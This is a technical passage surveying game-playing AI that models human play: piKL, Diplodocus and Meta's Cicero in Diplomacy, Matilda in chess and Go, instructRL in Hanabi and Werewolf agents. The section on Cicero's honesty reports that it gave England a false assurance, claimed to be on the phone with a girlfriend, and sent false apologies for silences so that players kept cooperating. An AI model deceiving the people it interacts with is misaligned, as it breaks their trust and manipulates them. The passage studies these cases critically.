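Bakhtin and colleagues also prove a result about regret, which is how much more a player would have scored by using the best single policy in every round. For each type of player, total regret on the penalised score grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds, whatever the others do, so average regret per round shrinks to zero. The bound loosens as λ gets smaller, but a suitable step size still limits growth to the square root of the number of rounds. In two-player zero-sum games, the policies themselves, not just their averages, converge to the penalised game's only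 equilibrium. With seven players, the theorem guarantees that each player has low regret within the one-turn game that the planner sets up. It doesn't establish that the estimated values are right or that people behave like the assumed types.

### How self-play produced Diplodocus

Planning with DiL-piKL did little better than hedge when the networks were trained only on human games. It helped more when Bakhtin and colleagues also used it in self-play to train new networks for an agent they named Diplodocus.

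Training began with a policy and a value function learned from about 46,000 webDiplomacy games, using only the moves of the better half of the players. A fixed copy of this policy served as the anchor. Starting from these two networks, the agent trained by self-play as DORA had, but with DiL-piKL in place of regret matching. On each turn of a training game, each player drew a λ at random and sampled its move from the policy for that λ. The proposal network learned to predict the policy for a randomly chosen λ.

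Because the types are chosen at random, the training games contain positions that arise from both habitual and calculating play, and the proposal network learns to suggest the moves of both kinds of player. The value function learns what a position is worth when players continue in a human way but blunder less than an imitator does. The lower blunder rate matters in positions such as stalemate lines, which are defensive formations that hold only as long as the defender gives exactly the right orders. An imitator sometimes gets these orders wrong, so a value function based on its play would underrate the defence. Diplodocus didn't need DORA's double-oracle step, since the anchor already supplied enough variety.

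Bakhtin and colleagues trained two versions of Diplodocus: Diplodocus-Low, which used types with λ = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, and Diplodocus-High, which used λ = 0.01 and λ = 0.1. When playing, both assumed four types, with λ from 0.0001 to 0.1, and used λ = 0.0001 for their own moves. On the opening turn, they used larger values to make their openings more varied and more like people's.

### Why a human starting point was not enough

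Bakhtin and colleagues tested a simpler method that starts self-play from a human policy and leaves out the penalty. Their agent, DNVI, trained like DORA but began with networks that had learned from human games. It became steadily worse at predicting people's moves as training went on. By the end, both DNVI and DORA were far behind Diplodocus-High at predicting moves in about 630 human games held back for testing, and they also scored much lower against six human-like agents.

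On the narrow road, starting self-play from human play would have been enough to preserve the human convention. If most drivers go right, going right is already the best reply, so self-play wouldn't change it. But human play in Diplomacy isn't an equilibrium, because people overlook good moves and hold grudges, so self-play finds improvements in the first round. Each improvement changes the best replies for the other copies, and after many rounds of adjusting to each other, the copies can settle on conventions that no person uses. The human games affect only the starting point, so nothing later in training brings the agents back to human play. Paquette and colleagues ran into the same problem in 2019 when they continued training their imitator, DipNet, by reinforcement learning. It became stronger among self-play agents but weaker among human-like ones.

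Taking the candidate moves from people during self-play doesn't solve the problem either. DNVI-NPU, the variant of DORA that does this, predicted only 37.8% of human orders in tests by Jacob and colleagues, compared with 29.1% for DORA. Search could still choose the candidate that people were least likely to play. piKL, by contrast, applies its penalty at every position in every training game, so search departs from human play only when the expected gain outweighs the penalty.

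### Scores against other agents

Bakhtin and colleagues first tested Diplodocus in seven-player games, drawing the players at random from a pool of eight existing agents and the agent under test. Diplodocus-Low scored 29% and Diplodocus-High 28%. DNVI-NPU scored 20%, DNVI 15% and DORA 13%, each with a standard error of 1 point.

Another agent, BRBot, scored 18%. It trained in the same way as Diplodocus, except that one player in each game had λ = 0 and the other six imitated people. BRBot is therefore an approximate best response to cloned human play. It is an important comparison because it uses human data and self-play but not piKL's model of how people improve on habit.

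The pool may have suited Diplodocus because five of its eight members also used DiL-piKL. Those five were meant to resemble people, but an agent trained to expect such players should do well among them whether or not people play that way.

### The tournament with 62 people

Bakhtin and colleagues then arranged 200 games of no-press Diplomacy between agents and people. They recruited 62 players, from beginners to experts, through webDiplomacy and Diplomacy mailing lists. Each game had six people and one agent, and each of four agents played 50 games. All the players were anonymous, and the people knew that one of their opponents was a program but not which one, so they couldn't agree to eliminate it. The researchers paid them by the hour, whatever their results, to discourage cheating by collusion.

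Players had five minutes per turn, and games ended at random so that nobody could plan for the last turn. From the game year 1909, a game had a 20% chance of ending each year, rising to 40% from 1913. The table shows the agents' scores and their Elo ratings, which also account for the strength of the opponents and the country each player drew. The ranks cover the 43 participants (four agents and 39 people) who played at least five games.

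| Agent | Average score | Standard error | Elo | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 4 points | 181 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 4 points | 152 | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% | 4 points | 119 | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 3 points | −20 | 32 |

The person in second place averaged 25% over 13 games. Two people had higher averages than Diplodocus-High, but one played only two games and the other only one. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that Diplodocus plays at least at the level of the experts in this group, but say the results don't show that it is better than the best of them.

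Diplodocus-High scored 4 points more than BRBot, but the standard error of that difference is nearly 6 points, so chance could easily account for it. Its 14-point lead over DORA is almost three times the standard error. The tournament therefore gives good evidence that human data helps an agent play with people, but only weak evidence that piKL uses the data better than a best response to imitators does.

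Another problem was that the outside contractor running the games ended roughly the first 80 too early, with too many stopping between 1909 and 1911. Bakhtin and colleagues corrected this as soon as they noticed it. The agents had trained for the intended distribution of endings and the people had planned for it, so results from those games may not show how either would have done under the announced rules.

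### What three experts thought of the agents

Bakhtin and colleagues also asked three expert players to judge the agents from their games. Each expert studied seven games by each agent, one played as each country, without knowing which agent was which. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to work with. Two preferred Diplodocus-Low on both counts, and one preferred Diplodocus-High.

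The experts disagreed sharply about the details. One called Diplodocus-Low's play exceptional, and another called it very weak. Their assessments of Diplodocus-High's cooperation ranged from low to very strong. Some of this disagreement may be due to the games they saw, because no two experts studied the same ones.

Their comments also describe what could make a strong agent hard to work with. When another player declined an alliance, Diplodocus-High often kept proposing the same one instead of looking for an alternative. Diplodocus-Low signalled and supported its allies well, but seemed to reconsider its alliances every turn, which sometimes undid the benefit. BRBot sent supportive signals to everyone at once, which one expert pointed out gives the other players no information. DORA misjudged what people were likely to do and didn't account for players who wanted revenge.

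### Best responses and the need for data

BRBot's weakness may come from training against bots that imitate people. These bots make bad moves more often than people do, because they reproduce the general pattern of human play without the calculation behind it. A bot trained as a best response to them learns to wait for blunders that human opponents seldom make. One of the experts noticed that BRBot did best when its neighbours made severe mistakes.

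Evidence from Hanabi also supports this approach. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) presents piKL3, which keeps search, imitation and reinforcement learning close to a policy learned from human games. In two large experiments with people, piKL3 did better than an agent trained as an ordinary best response to an imitation policy. This supports piKL on the comparison that the Diplomacy tournament left open, although Hanabi is purely cooperative.

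piKL3's main limitation is that it needs a large amount of human data to learn its anchor. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) has since explored how far this amount can be reduced in driving. It trains anchors on different numbers of recorded driving scenarios, then runs self-play for 20 billion steps with a penalty for leaving the anchor. The penalty applies in situations the agent reaches in self-play, not only in recorded ones. The method also reverses the KL divergence to $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau \,\|\, \pi)$, which penalises an agent most for neglecting things that people often do, while piKL's version penalises it most for doing things that people rarely do. Jacob and colleagues found that the exact form wasn't critical in their own experiments.

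### Matilda: learning when people calculate

The factor exp(*Q*/λ) in piKL assumes that people respond to a gain in score by the same rule in every position. Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, instead trains a network to learn when strong players depart from their habits. Matilda begins with Maia-3, a recent network that predicts human chess moves from the position and the players' ratings. Maia-3 suggests its 16 most likely moves, and the chess engine Stockfish scores them. A small network then compares the 16 moves and gives each one an adjustment δ:

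$$p(a) \;\propto\; \tau(a)\,\exp\big(\delta(a)\big)$$

This has the same form as the piKL policy, with a learned adjustment in place of *Q*(*a*)/λ. Before training, every δ is zero, so Matilda gives exactly the same predictions as Maia-3. The aim of training also differs, since Matilda learns to predict human moves, not to win.

Matilda improved on Maia-3 most for the strongest players. Carlson compared the models' prediction error, which is larger when a model gives less probability to the move the person made. Matilda's error was lower than Maia-3's by 0.5% for players rated 2500 to 2600, 4.3% at 2800 to 2900, and 21.9% above 3000. The games above 3000 include slower ones, which Maia-3 wasn't trained for. In fast games alone, the reduction was 18.5%, and the share of moves predicted correctly rose from 60.1% to 66.1%. The results above 3000 come from only 105 people, because Carlson removed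 accounts that belonged to engines or to players flagged for breaking the site's rules, and these were most of the accounts at that level. Below 2500, Matilda has no engine scores and performs about the same as Maia-3.

To check that the search was responsible, Carlson trained pairs of networks on the same data, with and without the engine's scores. For players above 3000, the scores reduced the error by 9.6%, and scores from a different engine, Lc0, reduced it by 6.6%. The benefit was greatest, at 41%, where Maia-3's top move was a tactical mistake and the player chose the engine's best move instead. Where the player chose some other move, the engine's scores made the predictions about 4% worse. Search helps predict strong players' moves overall because these players often calculate their way to the best move.

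The same design worked in Go, with KataGo providing both the model of human play and the search. Adding search results reduced the error by 2.2% for professional games from 2025 and by 1.8% for games from 2014 and 2015, before players could have learned such moves from strong programs. For amateurs, it made practically no difference. However, Carlson used a less thorough search for those games, which may have hidden a small effect. In both games, Carlson tested how well Matilda predicts people, but not how well it plays with or against them.

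## Cicero: linking negotiation in language to planning

Diplodocus uses the board and players' past orders to predict what they will do. In full-press Diplomacy, players also exchange messages. England may promise to leave the English Channel, and may or may not mean it. An agent therefore has to take account of what other players tell it and send messages that fit its own orders. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues) describes how Meta's Cicero does this with a planner based on piKL and a language model that writes messages about the moves the planner chooses.

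Meta's *CICERO* (2022) first predicts what every player will do. It then refines these predictions by planning, and chooses moves for itself and for the player it is talking to. The language model writes several candidate messages about those moves, and filters remove the bad ones. Cicero plans again whenever it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it plays the orders in its latest plan.

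### Predicting moves from a conversation

Cicero's first predictions come from its anchor policy, which is trained by behavioural cloning on human games with messages. The policy predicts the orders of all seven players from the board, their recent orders and the messages that Cicero has seen. For example, if England agrees to leave the Channel, the policy gives that order a higher probability.

An agent that simply followed this policy would be easy to fool, because any player could get it to make a move by thanking it for agreeing to do so. The supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the policy assigned a 94% probability to England convoying an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to convoy the army to Belgium instead. England had made no such agreement, but the policy now assigned the Belgium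 convoy a probability of 85%. In human games, people rarely send such thanks unless there really is an agreement, so the policy had learned that the thanks predict the move.

Cicero also uses the anchor policy to narrow the options. For each player, it draws 30 sets of orders from the anchor policy and up to 1,024 from a faster policy that ignores messages. The faster policy comes from self-play, so it can contribute good moves that people seldom consider. Cicero adds the 30 most likely sets from the faster policy to the 30 from the anchor policy, then keeps the 35 to which the anchor policy assigns the highest probability.

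### Planning with one player at a time

When messages are private, planning for all seven players together, as Diplodocus does, would give players information they don't have. If Cicero is playing Italy and tells Austria that it will move to Venice, France shouldn't be able to respond to that plan. Cicero therefore runs DiL-piKL separately with each of the other six players, using only the messages it has exchanged with that player. In each of a run's 256 rounds, Cicero and the other player draw their orders, the faster policy supplies orders for the remaining five, and the value function scores the resulting board.

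Both players in the pair draw λ from six equally likely values between 0.001 and 0.3. Because the anchor now depends on the messages, a player with a high λ does what the conversation suggests. During play, Cicero predicts whether someone will keep a promise from how people usually behave after such a conversation and from what that player would gain by breaking it, without using a separate lie detector.

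Suppose England has promised to withdraw, and the anchor policy gives a 90% chance that it will and a 10% chance that it will attack. If attacking would raise England's expected score by 5 percentage points, averaging the piKL policies for the six values of λ gives a 60% chance of an attack. If attacking would cost England 2 points, the chance is only 4%. (These scores are invented, and the calculation holds the other players' moves fixed and leaves out an adjustment that Cicero makes to λ in uncertain positions.)

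### Allowing for conversations that Cicero can't see

The six runs give a separate prediction for each player, but the other players also talk among themselves. Germany may have agreed to support France into either Ruhr or Munich, and nothing in Cicero's input shows which. If Cicero drew the two players' orders independently, Germany would often support a move that France wasn't making.

Cicero corrects for this by drawing 1,000 combinations of orders for the other six players and giving each combination *a* a weight:

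$$w(a) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(a)}{\prod_{j} \pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(a_j)}$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the faster policy from self-play, which predicts the players' orders jointly. The numerator is the probability it gives to the whole combination, and the denominator is the probability the combination would have if the players chose independently. Combinations that require coordination get weights above 1, and mismatched ones get weights below 1.

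Suppose Cicero's separate predictions give Germany an 80% chance of supporting a move to Ruhr and France a 50% chance of moving to each of the two provinces. Under the joint policy, each player is equally likely to choose either province, but the support matches the move 90% of the time. A matching pair then has a weight of 0.45/0.25 = 1.8, and a mismatched pair 0.05/0.25 = 0.2.

| Germany supports a move to | France moves to | Separate predictions | Weight | Reweighted |
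|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruhr | Ruhr | 40% | 1.8 | 72% |
| Ruhr | Munich | 40% | 0.2 | 8% |
| Munich | Ruhr | 10% | 0.2 | 2% |
| Munich | Munich | 10% | 1.8 | 18% |

Cicero now predicts a mismatch 10% of the time instead of 50%. It also predicts that France will move to Ruhr 74% of the time, because of its information about Germany.

Finally, Cicero chooses the orders that maximise

$$u(a_i, \pi_{-i}) + \lambda \log \tau(a_i), \qquad \lambda = 0.003$$

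where *u* is the expected score against the reweighted predictions and τ is the anchor policy. The penalty is light. If people in Cicero's position would be ten times less likely to play one set of orders than another, it needs to be worth only 0.7 percentage points more. In a question-and-answer session on Reddit, Noam Brown of the Cicero team, posting as MetaAI_Official, described what happens when every option has the same value, such as when Cicero is certain to lose. It then plays as a person might, which can include retaliating against whoever attacked it.

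### Three replies from England

Bakhtin and colleagues show how messages affect the planner in a position where Cicero, playing France, is stuck in a fight with England. Both would gain by ending it. Cicero has proposed a truce so that England can concentrate on Russia and France on Italy, and they compare three of England's possible replies.

In the first scenario, England agrees to leave the Channel if Cicero, playing France, returns its fleet to the North Atlantic. Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England will withdraw to the North Sea. It moves its fleet back as agreed and begins to move its armies away from the coast.

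In the second, England refuses, saying that France has been fighting it all game and can't be trusted. Cicero now predicts about a 90% chance of an English attack. It keeps its armies on the coast and sends its fleet to attack Edinburgh.

In the third, England agrees but also asks France to move its units out of Kiel and Holland. The planner calculates that this would leave France too vulnerable, so Cicero withdraws its fleet but keeps its armies where they can defend the coast. England's message changes Cicero's prediction of England's moves, but Cicero still compares its own options by their expected scores, so it can accept part of a proposal and reject the rest.

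### Self-play without simulated talk

The planner needs a value function, which can't be learned well from human games alone. The webDiplomacy records contain only about 100,000 final results, and a game's result is a very noisy estimate of the value of a position halfway through. Self-play can supply more games, but players in full-press Diplomacy coordinate by talking, and having language models negotiate in every training game would have taken a huge amount of compute.

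Bakhtin and colleagues avoided this by using the traces that negotiation leaves in people's orders. When Germany and France have made an agreement, Germany's support tends to match France's move. A policy trained to predict all seven players' orders together can learn these patterns without seeing any messages. The researchers used such a policy as a joint anchor in self-play. In this version of piKL, *a* is a set of orders for all the players, and its probability is

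$$\pi(a) \;\propto\; \tau(a)\,\exp\!\left(\sum_i \frac{Q_i(a_i)}{\lambda}\right)$$

If each player had a separate anchor, Germany and France would often fail to match their orders in the training games, and the value function would underrate their alliance. The joint anchor preserves their coordination and, like Diplodocus's anchor, stays fixed throughout training.

With 35 candidates for each player, there are more than 60 billion combinations, so the training method samples a few and moves the policy a small step towards the result. Brown and colleagues tested the value function by playing one agent against six imitators that coordinated with each other. The agent scored 55% with the new value function, compared with 47% with one trained by Diplodocus's method. In a pool of agents that planned independently, it scored 22% with the new value function and 26% with the other. The joint anchor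 therefore seems to help when the other players coordinate, as people do in full-press games.

### Turning the plan into a message

Cicero conditions each message on an intent, which is a set of planned actions for the speaker and the listener. The speaker's actions are the orders that Cicero currently plans to play. For the listener, Cicero considers orders that the planner predicts the listener may well play and that people would be likely to discuss at that point in the conversation, then picks the ones that are best for Cicero. Because the planner predicts that players will favour moves that benefit them, the resulting proposal often suits both sides, and it can be a move that the listener hadn't considered.

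The language model that writes the message has 2.7 billion parameters. Meta pretrained it on internet text, then trained it on the messages from a collection of 125,261 human games, 40,408 of which included messages. The model receives the conversation, the board, the recent orders and the intent as text, together with a player rating from 1 to 5. Cicero always sets the rating to 5 so that the model imitates strong players.

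Different intents produce different messages from the same position. If England plans to land an army in Belgium with French help, the model generates a message requesting France's support. If England plans to move to Norway and help France take Belgium, the message offers support instead. The language model doesn't have to determine which moves are legal and worthwhile because the planner has already done that.

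In one of Meta's sample games, Cicero played Germany and negotiated with France over several messages. The two were at war, and France now faced pressure from Italy. Cicero asked for Munich back and for control of Holland. France agreed to leave Munich if it could have Liverpool and if Germany didn't attack London, and Cicero accepted.

A separate model decides whether Cicero writes to a player. Because this model imitates average players, it would have sent too few messages. The top 5% of players on webDiplomacy sent almost 2.5 times as many messages per turn as the average player. Meta added rules that made Cicero start more conversations, especially in the first two years of the game and when its plan involved cooperation.

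### Labelling 12.9 million messages

To train the language model to follow intents, Meta needed an intent for each of the 12.9 million messages in the human games. The records contain the messages and orders, but not what players had in mind when they wrote. The simplest label would be the orders that the two players went on to give, but a player may have been lying or may have changed plans later in the turn.

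Lies would be especially harmful. Suppose England promises to support France into Holland and then attacks France. If the promise were labeled with the attack, the language model would learn to write friendly promises when the planner intends to attack.

Meta instead trained another model to predict orders from conversations, and removed likely lies from that model's training data. To find them, the researchers used a dialogue model to estimate how likely a player was to begin the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn", and left out the 5% of turns with the highest scores. The labelling model learned mostly from people who did what they said, so it tends to predict that players will keep their word. It would label England's promise with the support that England offered, so the language model still trains on the lie, but with a label that matches the message.

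To deal with changes of plan, the researchers gave the labelling model only the conversation up to the message in question. They also added a line from each player confirming that they had entered the orders, which made the model treat the latest proposal as agreed. They tested the labels on 194 messages that they had labelled by hand. Each row of this table adds one improvement to the row above:

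| Labelling method | Predictions that contained the right orders |
|---|---|
| Basic model | 77% |
| Training starts from a dialogue model | 87% |
| Added lines confirming the orders | 93% |
| Likely lies removed from training | 97% |

### Whether intents improved the messages

Two expert players on the team judged unfiltered messages from three versions of the language model in 126 situations. The first version saw only the conversation, the second also saw the state of the game, and the third, which Cicero uses, also received an intent.

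| Input to the language model | Consistent with the game | Consistent with the plan | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| With the state of the game | 84% | 83% | 29% |
| With an intent as well | 87% | 93% | 37% |

Information about the game helped most in preventing factual mistakes, while intents helped most in keeping messages consistent with the plan. The experts didn't know which version wrote each message, but they chose situations they found interesting, so the percentages may not apply to ordinary turns.

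It is less clear that intents helped Cicero win. Brown and colleagues also ran simulated games in which one agent played against six imitators that exchanged messages. Cicero scored 32.0%, and a version without intents or filters scored 35.5%. A version that sent no messages scored 13.7%, but the content of the messages seemed to matter little. When the researchers made Cicero send about four times as many messages, its score rose to 50.4%. The imitators had learned from human games that people who send each other many friendly messages are usually allies, so an agent could exploit them by sending many messages, almost regardless of content.

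The simulations give clearer evidence that the planner improved play. An imitator scored 4.5% against six copies of Cicero. When Cicero used a value function learned from human games alone, its score against six imitators fell from 32.0% to 25.8%.

People may react very differently to careless messages, but the team never tested this. A member posting as MetaAI_Official said they hadn't tried a version without intents or one without dialogue in games with people. They expected such an agent to frustrate the other players and quickly be recognised as an AI. As *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) points out, the original work therefore leaves it unclear whether Cicero succeeded because of its language or its strategy.

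### Filtering out bad messages

Even with intents, the language model sometimes contradicted itself or discussed impossible moves. Cicero filters out such messages mainly with 16 classifiers trained to tell real human messages from corrupted ones. The researchers corrupted messages by, for example, replacing place names, or hiding half the words and having a model without access to the board fill them in. Cicero rejects a message if any classifier is confident enough that it is nonsense.

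The classifiers caught 83% of the nonsense in a test of 362 messages. In Cicero's league games, they rejected 53% of everything the language model wrote. Filters this strict could favour empty replies like "ok", which rarely contain mistakes, but filtering reduced the median message length by only 7.3% in a test of this effect.

Another filter is meant to catch messages that contradict the intent. It rejects a message if adding it to the conversation makes Cicero's planned orders noticeably less likely, according to a model that predicts orders from dialogue. In a test, it caught 65% of contradictions but also rejected 24% of the other messages. The 65% figure is rough because the test contained only 20 contradictions.

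Because the intent contains Cicero's real orders, a message to a player it is about to attack may reveal the attack. A third filter guards against this. For each of eight candidate messages, it reruns the planner to predict the recipient's response and estimates the expected score of Cicero's planned orders. If the best and worst candidates differ by at least 0.7 percentage points of expected score, or by a factor of 1.1, it discards the worst three. When experts had a preference between an accepted and a rejected message, they chose the accepted one 62% of the time, modestly better than chance.

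Simpler rules block insults, repeated messages and topics on which the model has no information, such as time zones and internet problems.

### The online league

Cicero played 40 games in a league on webDiplomacy between 19 August and 13 October 2022. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, and games ended after the in-game year 1908. To keep up, Cicero used a separate machine for its conversation with each opponent. It sent 5,277 messages, about 132 per game.

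Cicero's average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second of the 19 who had played at least five. The person ranked first in that smaller group averaged 35.1% over 11 games. Within the league, Cicero also won an eight-game tournament that ranked participants by their best three games.

The website told its users that it took part in AI research. Unlike in the Diplodocus tournament, however, the researchers didn't tell players which games included an AI. Brown and colleagues wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as a person, and feared that players would treat it differently if they knew it was an AI. In their earlier experiments without messages, some players had tried to identify the agent so they could attack it. The researchers told everyone about Cicero after the league had finished,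 and asked players for permission to publish their conversations.

No in-game message suggested that a player believed Cicero was an AI, although one person voiced a suspicion in a chat after a game. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that the short turns helped Cicero pass as human, because its mistakes resembled those people make in a hurry. They expect longer negotiations to be harder.

The league games also provide some evidence that talking changed what Cicero did. Brown and colleagues counted how often one player supported another's move and both gave matching orders. Cicero took part in 2.6 of these supported moves per game. The orders it planned at the start of each turn, before any messages, would have produced 2.1, and Diplodocus-High's orders in the same positions would have produced 1.6. The human players averaged 3.5, so Cicero still coordinated less than they did.

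### How honest Cicero was

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it spoke with. Andrew Goff, an expert player who worked on it, told Vice that Cicero performed better when it didn't lie, even if that meant telling players it was attacking them. Posting as MetaAI_Official, he wrote that it only "lied" by accident, because its messages matched its plan when it sent them but it sometimes changed the plan afterwards.

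Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) dispute this in *AI Deception*, based on transcripts of the games. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England it would defend them if anyone invaded there, and afterwards told Germany it was ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that this can't have been a change of plan, because the agreement with Germany came first.

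Cicero's design may explain this. The planner chooses orders only for the current turn, while the later orders in an intent come from a model that imitates people. A promise about a future turn may therefore be unrelated to what Cicero later plans. The filters also miss some contradictions. England received a false assurance either way, but that doesn't show that the planner had calculated the benefits of deceiving England.

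Intents also don't constrain what Cicero says about subjects other than orders. Park and colleagues report that when a player asked where Cicero had been during a ten-minute outage, it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Markus Zijlstra, another expert player on the team, describes a more useful falsehood in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026). When Cicero planned something that a player would dislike, it often sent that player nothing, because the filters had rejected every honest message as strategically harmful. On the next turn, it would apologise for not seeing the player's message in time. Players often accepted this and kept cooperating, although the excuse stopped working if Cicero repeated it. Zijlstra presumes that Cicero learned the apology from people, who often say something similar after a silence.

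His explanation of the silences doesn't quite fit the published design, in which the value filter discards only three of eight messages. Other filters may have rejected the rest, or the value filter may have worked differently in those games.

### What the planner doesn't consider

Cicero evaluates a message only by its effect on the current turn's orders, and Bakhtin and colleagues point out that it doesn't model how the message might affect its relationship with a player over the rest of the game. When it considers breaking a promise to a player, the planner doesn't estimate how much less that player will believe it in later turns. Cicero can still behave fairly consistently, because the anchor policy reflects how people respond to past conversations and the final choice of orders slightly favours those that fit the dialogue.

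The intents are also limited. An intent can specify that France should support England into Belgium, but not that Cicero should ask what France is worried about, explain an earlier move or reveal a secret to win trust. The language model may do these things because people do, but the planner can't choose to do them. The researchers considered intents that specified a message's tone or the actions of third parties, but these would have been harder to label in human games, harder for the planner to select and more likely to give the language model unfamiliar combinations. The existing intents already caused the last problem when Cicero planned an attack, since people rarely announce their attacks honestly.

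Cicero also relies on extensive human records and specialised components, as *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) notes. Its anchor policy, labelling model and language model all learned from tens of thousands of Diplomacy games in which people negotiated, and few other games have comparable records.

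## Language models as the source of candidate moves and prior probabilities

A pretrained language model may be able to replace large records of human games. Its training text probably includes rule books, strategy guides and discussions of games, so it may already contain some of what Cicero learned from webDiplomacy. *Democratizing Diplomacy* reports that a model with 24 billion parameters can reliably finish games of full-press Diplomacy without game-specific training.

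In this approach, the language model supplies a prior, meaning probabilities or candidate moves produced before any search, and the final choice comes from a planner or self-play. Researchers have tried this in several different ways, some of which rely on game records more than one would expect from this description.

### A written instruction in place of human games

Self-play can settle on any of several equally good conventions, and the score doesn't show which one people expect. *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (Hu and Sadigh, 2023) introduces instructRL, a method that lets a person state the convention in a sentence or two.

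The first test was a toy game with five balls, some worth +1 and the others −1. Alice can see the values and Bob can't. On each turn Alice says a number from 1 to 5, and Bob either picks up a ball or ends the game. Any ball he picks up goes back on the table worth −1. The natural convention is that Bob takes the ball Alice names and quits when she repeats a number. Ordinary self-play also learns to score perfectly, but with arbitrary codes in which "three" might mean ball five.

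In instructRL, a simple program describes in words what Bob has just observed. A language model reads this along with the instruction, which here tells Bob to select the same number as his partner, and gives a probability $p_{\mathrm{LLM}}(a)$ for each of his actions. Bob trains by Q-learning, a method that learns the expected score *Q*(*a*) of each action by trial and error. Apart from occasional random exploration, he takes the action

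$$a^* = \arg\max_a \big[\,Q(a) + \lambda \log p_{\mathrm{LLM}}(a)\,\big]$$

InstructRL is closely related to piKL, whose policy is proportional to τ(*a*) exp(*Q*(*a*)/λ). The most likely action under that policy is the one with the highest *Q*(*a*) + λ log τ(*a*). InstructRL chooses this action, but τ is the language model's probabilities instead of the human anchor. Cicero's final choice of orders has the same form. A second version of instructRL uses a different learning algorithm and directly penalizes the score by λ times the KL divergence.

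With the instruction, all ten training runs arrived at the natural convention. The language model's prompt contained only Alice's latest number, so the model didn't determine when Bob should quit. Bob learned that from the score.

### Instructions in Hanabi

Experienced Hanabi players often use one kind of hint, such as colour, for cards to play now, and the other kind, rank, for cards to keep. Swapping the two works just as well. Hu and Sadigh wrote one instruction for each version. For every combination of a partner's last action and a possible reply, they asked GPT-3.5 whether the agent should make that reply under the instruction. They recorded each answer as ℓ = 1 for yes or ℓ = 0 for no, and turned the answers into probabilities:

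$$p_{\mathrm{LLM}}(a) = \frac{\exp(\beta\,\ell(a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\,\ell(a'))}$$

The log probabilities of a "yes" action and a "no" action then differ by β. Hu and Sadigh set β to 1 and λ to 0.15 at the start of Q-learning. The agent therefore prefers an action that fits the instruction unless another is worth over 0.15 points more, in a game with a maximum score of 25. They kept halving λ during training, which reduced this 0.15-point bonus to below 0.01 points by the end. A bonus that small has very little effect on the agent's score, but it can determine which of several equally good conventions the agent learns. Two copies of the instructed agent averaged 23.8 points with the colour instruction and 23.9 with the rank instruction, compared with 24.0 for plain Q-learning.

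All these agents started from an earlier Hanabi agent that played only cards it could tell were safe and gave hints no special meaning. With this start, even separate runs of plain Q-learning cooperated well with each other. The instruction therefore helped choose the convention but wasn't needed to make separate runs compatible. It also had to be used during training. When Hu and Sadigh added the bonus to an already trained Q-learning agent, its score with instructed partners rose by less than 0.2 points.

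The language model's part in this was small. For each instruction, its answers to all 3,852 questions matched those of a simple rule that the researchers had programmed by hand, so the rule could have replaced it in Hanabi. The convention came from the person who wrote the instruction. The language model adds convenience, because anyone can change the convention by rewriting a sentence. The method also tolerates some mistakes. A simpler wording led to wrong answers about 3% of the time, but the resulting agents were almost identical.

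Ten people each played one game with a plain Q-learning agent, one with an instructed agent whose instruction they hadn't seen, and one with the other instructed agent after reading its instruction.

| Partner | Average score | Standard error | Games lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | 9.80 | 3.35 | 5 of 10 |
| Instructed, instruction hidden | 7.80 | 3.23 | 6 of 10 |
| Instructed, instruction shown | 18.70 | 2.18 | 1 of 10 |

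The sample is tiny, but the gap of almost 11 points between the last two rows is nearly three times its standard error. Both rows cover the same pair of agents, so the gain came from telling people the convention. People who weren't told it did no better with the instructed agents than with ordinary self-play agents. The experiment shows that an instruction can produce an agent whose strategy can be described in a couple of sentences, and that people cooperate much better with the agent after reading that description. It doesn't show that language models know how people play.

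### Turning speech into a short list of moves

Hanabi has a short list of legal actions that is known in advance, but in Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, many of the most important moves are things players say. Xu, Gu and colleagues (2025) study a seven-player version in *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game*. Each night, two Werewolves secretly choose a victim, a Seer can check whether one player is a Werewolf, and a Doctor can protect one player. The other three players are Villagers. Each day, the survivors speak once in turn and then vote to eliminate someone.

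A planner can list the possible votes and victims but not the possible speeches. A language model can write speeches, but it tends to favour certain choices, even in rock-paper-scissors, and opponents can exploit the pattern. Xu, Gu and colleagues therefore have the language model write the speeches and a game solver work out which kinds of speech to make. Their method, latent-space policy optimisation, repeats a cycle:

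1. The language model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, plays 1,000 games against itself. For each speech it writes three strategically different candidates, and the program picks one at random.
2. An embedding model converts every speech into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. A clustering algorithm groups similar speeches, starting with three groups for Werewolves and two for each other role.
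3. The solver treats each group as a single action. This gives a game with a finite list of moves, in which it looks for a good policy.
4. Further training makes the language model more likely to write the kinds of speech that the solver favours. The cycle then starts again, with one more group per role.

The solver uses counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard method for poker. It accumulates regrets as DORA does, but for decisions throughout the game instead of a single turn. The value of a point *h* in the game to player *p* is

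$$v_p(h) = \sum_{z} P_{-p}(h)\,P(z \mid h)\,u_p(z)$$

The sum runs over the endings *z* that can follow *h*. $P_{-p}(h)$ is the probability that the other players' choices allow the game to reach *h*, $P(z \mid h)$ is the probability of then reaching *z*, and $u_p(z)$ is the player's payoff. Because $P_{-p}(h)$ leaves out the player's own choices, the player can still learn what to do in positions that its current policy avoids. As with DORA's method, the guarantee of reaching an equilibrium doesn't extend to seven players.

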